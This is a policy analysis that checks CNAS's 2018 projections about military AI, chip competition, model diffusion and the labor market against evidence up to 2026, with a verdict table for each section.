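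He expects this to take several decades. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, argues that the war in Ukraine is already making machine-speed "hyperwar" normal. That is plausible if the standard is how quickly one side can process information and strike, as it is for Kasapoglu. It doesn't meet Scharre's standard, because people still approve the strikes in Iran and operate most of the drones in Ukraine. Still, "several decades" looks slow for a technology that was in under 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 and was used in most strikes by one widely used drone model in 2026.

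### Jamming, tactics and decoys

In self-play, a program improves by competing against itself. CNAS suggested that one AI system could try to send a signal while another tried to jam it, so that both would learn new methods. Later that year, Robert Work, who wrote the primer's preface, said in an article reproduced by CNAS (2018) that no human would keep up with such systems. Militaries reveal little about their jamming methods, so the verdict is undecided.

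In Ukraine, the better-documented ways to counter jamming are simpler. AI guidance lets a drone finish its attack after losing the signal, and many drones trail a fiber-optic cable instead of using radio. Cable-guided models make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. CNAS did not anticipate the use of cables to avoid jamming.

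The claim that machine learning could produce new tactics in simulation was right. In 2020 a program that had learned by trial and error beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in DARPA's simulated dogfights. It often made head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which it would not have in a real battle.

CNAS also thought that generative networks could forge images or signals to serve as decoys. Ukraine and Russia both use decoys, but the well-known ones are physical, such as dummy vehicles and cheap drones that draw fire. CSIS found that AI recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. The claim about forged images and signals is undecided.

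### Maintenance and administration

According to the main report, AI "may be able to predict" when equipment will need maintenance, and automating office work "could save substantial sums of money". The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track its results.

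Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). But Stanley said in the same month that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses and "not good at" connecting its data on supply and procurement. Using software for budgeting also doesn't show that it saves money. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027. Both claims remain undecided.

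### Analysts and spies

CNAS correctly expected AI to transcribe and translate foreign material, summarize it and link scattered reports. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes a Ukrainian tool called Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages, and Palantir's Gotham, which looks for connections between equipment movements, satellite images and intelligence reports.

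The claim that AI would not replace analysts is harder to judge. CSIS's Ukraine study states that AI replaces 99 percent of human labor in extracting intelligence from text and sound, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Much of the work machines do also wasn't being done before. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts, so software that scans every image isn't replacing that many people.

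People still check the labels and approve the targets, so the claim holds in its plain sense. But CNAS also said machines would take over routine tasks so that analysts could concentrate on "understanding adversaries". Maven's former technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draw up responses. The verdict is right in direction but wrong in detail.

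CNAS also projected that facial recognition and large surveillance systems could make it harder to operate under an alias. In June 2025 the U.S. Justice Department's inspector general reported that a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel had used phone data and Mexico City's cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people he met. The cartel then intimidated or killed some of those people. The case shows the danger of surveillance, but not how much AI contributed to it. The main report also suggested that AI might help agencies invent detailed backstories for undercover officers, which would make aliases easier to maintain. The verdict on this projection is undecided.

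### The assumption of narrow AI

All three reports planned for narrow AI. In the primer, CNAS warned that such systems could fail suddenly outside their own domain and called general AI "hypothetical". The main report described AI as poor at reading comprehension and lacking common sense. These descriptions were fair in 2018, and the authors expected reading to improve. But they treated the lack of common sense as a lasting reason to leave interpretation to people.

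A single language model can now summarize an intercept, write software, answer an officer's question about the battlefield and suggest a course of action. The main report deals with such uses under separate headings, as if each would need its own tool. CNAS's claims about particular jobs, such as translating or fusing data, mostly proved correct because they didn't depend on how the machine would do them. Its claims about what work would be left for people were less accurate.

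Narrow AI was the right thing to plan for on the drones themselves. Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. These models are also brittle in the way the primer described, and need fresh data whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly notes that people have to modify and retrain such models for new conditions.

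The report's main omission was therefore the use of AI at headquarters, where a general-purpose model can help with planning as well as sorting. CNAS gave policymakers no advice on how to check a plausible written assessment of an enemy's intentions, which is harder than checking whether software has correctly identified a truck in an image. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had also expected too little of AI.

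| Claim | Report | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fuses data and cues people to targets | Main | Right | Maven Smart System, with more than 100,000 users |
| AI becomes more important for command | Main | Right | Officers use Maven to choose weapons and order strikes |
| Machines at the front act without waiting for approval | Main | Right, for some actions | Drones steer themselves through jamming |
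| Robots, swarms and autonomy quicken combat | Main | Right in direction but wrong in detail | Targeting software added speed; swarms remained experimental |
| Non-state groups use military AI | Main | Undecided | Armed groups use drones, but these need no AI |
| Humans have less control over war | Main | Cannot be scored | No date or measure of control |
| Self-play yields new jamming methods | Main | Undecided | Militaries reveal little about their methods |
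| Machine learning yields new tactics in simulation | Main | Right | DARPA's simulated dogfights, 2020 |
| Forged signatures serve as decoys | Main | Undecided | Familiar decoys are physical |
| AI predicts maintenance needs | Main | Undecided | Auditors found limited progress in 2022 |
| Automation saves substantial sums | Main | Undecided | Wider use, but savings not shown |
| AI summarizes, translates and links reports | Main | Right | Griselda, Gotham and Maven |
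| AI does not replace analysts | Main | Right in direction but wrong in detail | People remain, but AI also helps interpret intentions |
| Surveillance makes aliases harder to keep | Main | Undecided | Cameras exposed an FBI official's contacts; AI's part unknown |

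## The balance of power and the economy

In the companion report, CNAS expected AI to change some military technologies much more than others, as electricity had. Electricity made radio and radar possible, but in explosives it only replaced burning fuses with electric detonators. The combustion engine had made secure access to oil an element of national power, and CNAS asked what AI's equivalent of oil would be.

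"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" listed six possible elements of national power, without ranking them: large amounts of the right data, skilled people, computing resources, organizations able to adopt AI, cooperation between government and companies, and "the willingness to act". The last means a country's readiness to use AI despite concerns about privacy or other values. CNAS called its effect on national power an open question, so that element cannot be scored.

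### Data, chips and export controls

CNAS wrote that organizations with larger datasets had an advantage, but that data, unlike oil, isn't interchangeable. Phone records, for example, are useless for training a machine to interpret satellite images. The report also said that state control of the internet let China collect data more systematically than the United States could.

General-purpose language models weakened that advantage, because they learn largely from public text that developers in many countries can collect. Careful data selection can also make up for size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers pruned and curated its training data. Specialized data still matters for narrow systems such as Ukraine's drone guidance, so the claim about data was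 broadly right, though wrong in its details.

CNAS was right that greater computing resources would help in building cutting-edge systems, but it did not consider who makes the chips. If AI has an equivalent of oil, it is leading AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of them. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* notes that U.S. companies had designed more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers when Washington restricted sales in October 2022.

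Gregory Allen, who helped write both 2018 reports, focused his later work on chips. His CSIS paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that blocking only the best chips would have given Chinese chip designers a protected market, so in 2022 the United States also restricted chip design software, chipmaking equipment and the components for building that equipment. The chip rule covered processors that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, which large AI models need. It did not cover fast chips meant for single machines, such as game consoles.

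In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) cut the list of six elements to four: data, computing power, talent and institutions. Institutions cover much of what CNAS had said about adoption and public-private cooperation. Siddarth (2023), reviewing the book in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, reports that Scharre valued data quality above quantity. Scharre also pointed out that China restricts companies' data collection more tightly than the United States does, which weakens part of the 2018 argument about China's advantage.

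Scharre still considered institutions the most important element, and he wanted easier immigration for people with advanced degrees. CNAS had also written that countries able to train and attract talent would have an edge. The United States attracts researchers and leads in AI, but it also has the most chips and money, so it is unclear how much talent contributes to its lead.

### How large the American lead is

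Estimates of computing power differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures ownership and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips.

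Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Adding it to the ownership figure would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations account for chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. If all of them reached China and made up a share r of the total, the total would be

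300,000 / r.

That gives 375,000 chips if investigators caught 80 percent of the traffic and 3 million if they caught 10 percent. Epoch AI narrowed the range by making a second estimate from the number of gray-market sellers in China and how much each sold. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the estimates aren't fully independent because they share some cases. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

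China's own production can't yet replace what the controls block. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

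The United States could lose much of this lead by exporting chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. Gaps in benchmark scores and gaps in chips are on different scales, and a small difference in scores may take a great deal of computing to close. Still, CNAS was right that China would "likely" remain at the forefront.

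Chip controls have mattered more than data in the rivalry between governments. They have kept China short of compute, but its models are not far behind. The shortage may have a greater effect on how many people and businesses China can serve. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Two powers or many

CNAS contrasted AI with the space race, in which only the United States and the Soviet Union came close to leading. It wrote that competition in AI "will be much more multipolar and multisector".

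The distribution of computing power supports the view that AI has two leading powers. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. High costs explain much of this concentration. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 contained $7 billion of hardware, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of such systems was doubling every year.

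CNAS's "multipolar" projection was wrong by the standard it used when describing the space race, which was how many countries were close to being world leaders. Power is arguably spread more widely if it includes the ability to disrupt the leaders or to use frontier models. Taiwan makes the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Either could do great damage to both leaders by stopping shipments. Countries that can't train a frontier model can also download one. The "multisector" projection was right, since companies have rapidly increased their share of AI supercomputing while the shares held by governments and universities have fallen.

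CNAS also thought that AI "may provide the largest relative edge" to small, capital-rich countries such as Israel and Singapore, because machines could make up for a shortage of workers and soldiers. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* puts Singapore's share of world trade in AI-related goods at 7 percent, which is large for a city-state. But the amount of goods passing through a country's port is a poor measure of how much its economy or army gains from AI. The claim remains undecided. A proper test would compare growth in output per worker, or in military strength per soldier, across countries of different sizes.

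The companion report was more cautious about India and Russia. It repeated a projection that private AI investment in Russia would reach 28 billion rubles ($500 million) by 2020. It put investment at the time at 700 million rubles, so the projection implied a fortyfold increase in about three years. CNAS did not say what counted as investment, and venture capital, companies' spending on their own systems and sales of AI products would each give a different total. The projection is therefore marked undecided, and it doesn't count toward CNAS's score because the report was quoting it.

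### How trained models spread

In the companion report, CNAS observed that AI is hard to classify as hardware or software. Creating an advanced system takes expensive machines, but the finished product is a file that "in some cases could diffuse more easily". This was right and may be the most useful idea in the report.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model took to match a closed one's score. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

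These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

CNAS pictured less capable countries borrowing systems from the leaders, but in 2026 companies in the leading country, the United States, were borrowing from its rival, China. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The models are attractive because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Williams (2026),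 in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this alternative.

Easy copying doesn't make chips unimportant. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. Running the model therefore uses as much computing as training it did after

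6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens, or three times the length of the training text. A small intelligence agency may never get near that amount, but a company with millions of users will. An open model gives a poor country the ability to do a task, while the number of times it can do the task still depends on its chips.

In May 2018, Horowitz wrote that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries, or that the cost of computing might help "the rich get richer". Both have happened. Gaps in access to models have narrowed, but the rich have moved further ahead in the ability to build models and run them on a large scale.

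### Governments and AI companies

CNAS was right that governments would need to draw on private companies' innovations. The Pentagon's main targeting system comes from Palantir, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

CNAS also credited China with "a significant edge" in joining companies to the state through military-civil fusion, a policy of making commercial technology available to the armed forces. The United States did differ from China in this respect. Google employees publicly refused to work on Project Maven in 2018. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk.

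China's policy had a drawback that CNAS did not mention. The United States had tried to block chip sales only to the Chinese military. In 2015 it barred Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, which then got them through shell companies. Allen argues in his CSIS paper that military-civil fusion made it impossible to separate military buyers from civilian ones, so Washington cut off both. Chinese companies then lost legal access to the best chips. Without good evidence of what the army gained from closer ties with companies, the claim that the policy gave China an edge is undecided.

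The claim that adopting AI well would matter more than inventing it is also undecided. The United States leads in building models and has used them in war on a large scale, so its experience doesn't show which matters more. A country that adopts AI quickly but invents little of it would be a better test. Ukraine comes closest with its drones, but it also depends on foreign weapons and money.

CNAS warned of "a race to the bottom in AI safety" in which countries put reliability aside in order to be first. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon pressed the company to drop limits on the use of its models. But that dispute was about who sets those limits, whereas CNAS was worried about accidents with unreliable systems. The verdict is undecided until there is a confirming case, in which a government skipped a known safety step because a rival was catching up.

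### Young workers

The main report's economic claims begin with the finding that automation was "likely to hit younger workers the hardest". When CNAS matched McKinsey's estimates with workers' ages, the score for an age group a was in effect

A(a) = Σ w(a, s) × m(s),

where w(a, s) is the share of that group working in sector s and m(s) is the share of the sector's tasks that machines could do. Workers aged 16 to 24 scored highest. CNAS explained that they were more likely to do routine work and less likely to be highly educated.

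The method assumes that a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same sector do equally automatable work, so any difference it finds between age groups has to come from the sectors they work in. It therefore could not have detected the pattern that economists reported in 2025, which appears among people in the same occupation.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known study. CNAS had cited Brynjolfsson on the possibility of a "labor-light economy". The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest U.S. payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in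 the same occupations held steady or grew.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies stopped a pandemic hiring spree, both of which would hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors compared jobs within the same firm to remove the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. Their method can't rule out a shock that leads firms to cut only their junior staff in exposed jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption across the labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a loss confined to people in their early twenties in certain occupations would barely show in national totals.

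Two other studies point to weaker hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings covering about 285,000 U.S. firms. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to firms that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed.

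The projection is therefore right in direction but wrong in detail, because CNAS seems to have picked the right group for the wrong reason. Software development is neither routine in the sense used in 2018 nor work for the poorly educated. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that AI replaces book knowledge, which recent graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. The youngest workers in their study were 22, so it doesn't cover the teenagers in CNAS's highest-risk group.

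The different cause matters for policy. CNAS saw a "silver lining" in young people having the most time to get an education, and it wanted college to be more affordable. Both are less help to graduates who can't get a first job to gain experience.

CNAS also projected that automation would make education matter more to workers' prospects. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the largest declines among graduates of middling universities, and smaller ones among graduates of the most and least selective. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers tended to be better educated and better paid. Neither result fits the projection well, but the claim is undecided, because exposed workers aren't necessarily harmed and a few years of weak hiring don't settle what a degree is worth over a career.

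The main report warned that if AI job losses accelerated, they "could unleash a larger wave of populism and nationalism", and that conflict might follow if people blamed other countries. The warning remains undecided because the job losses measured so far are small and concentrated among the young. The fight over chips has produced plenty of economic nationalism, but it grew out of military rivalry rather than anger about lost jobs.

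| Claim | Report | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger datasets give an advantage | Companion | Right in direction but wrong in detail | Language models learn largely from public text; curation can offset size |
| Greater compute helps build leading systems | Companion | Right | U.S. and China dominate frontier training (Poleg) |
| Talent gives countries an edge | Companion | Undecided | Hard to separate from chips and money |
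| Willingness to act adds to power | Companion | Cannot be scored | CNAS left the effect open |
| China stays at the forefront | Companion | Right | Performance gap of 6 percent in June 2026 |
| Competition is much more multipolar than the space race | Companion | Wrong | Only two countries are close to leading |
| Competition is multisector | Companion | Right | Companies' growing share of AI supercomputing |
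| Israel and Singapore gain the largest relative edge | Companion | Undecided | Trade figures don't measure the gain |
| AI is costly to create, then spreads more easily | Companion | Right | Open-weight models trail by months |
| Governments need private companies' AI | Companion | Right | Palantir's role in Maven; Pentagon contracts |
| China gains from joining companies to the state | Companion | Undecided | Military gains unknown; companies lost access to chips |
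| Adoption matters more than invention | Companion | Undecided | The United States leads in both |
| Rivalry weakens safety | Companion | Undecided | No clear case of a skipped safety step |
| Russian private AI investment reaches 28 billion rubles by 2020 | Companion, quoting others | Undecided; not counted | "Investment" not defined |
| Automation hits the youngest hardest | Main | Right in direction but wrong in detail | Losses at ages 22 to 25, but in skilled work |
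| Education counts for more | Main | Undecided | Exposed workers tend to be better educated |
| AI job losses feed nationalism and conflict | Main | Undecided | Measured losses remain small |
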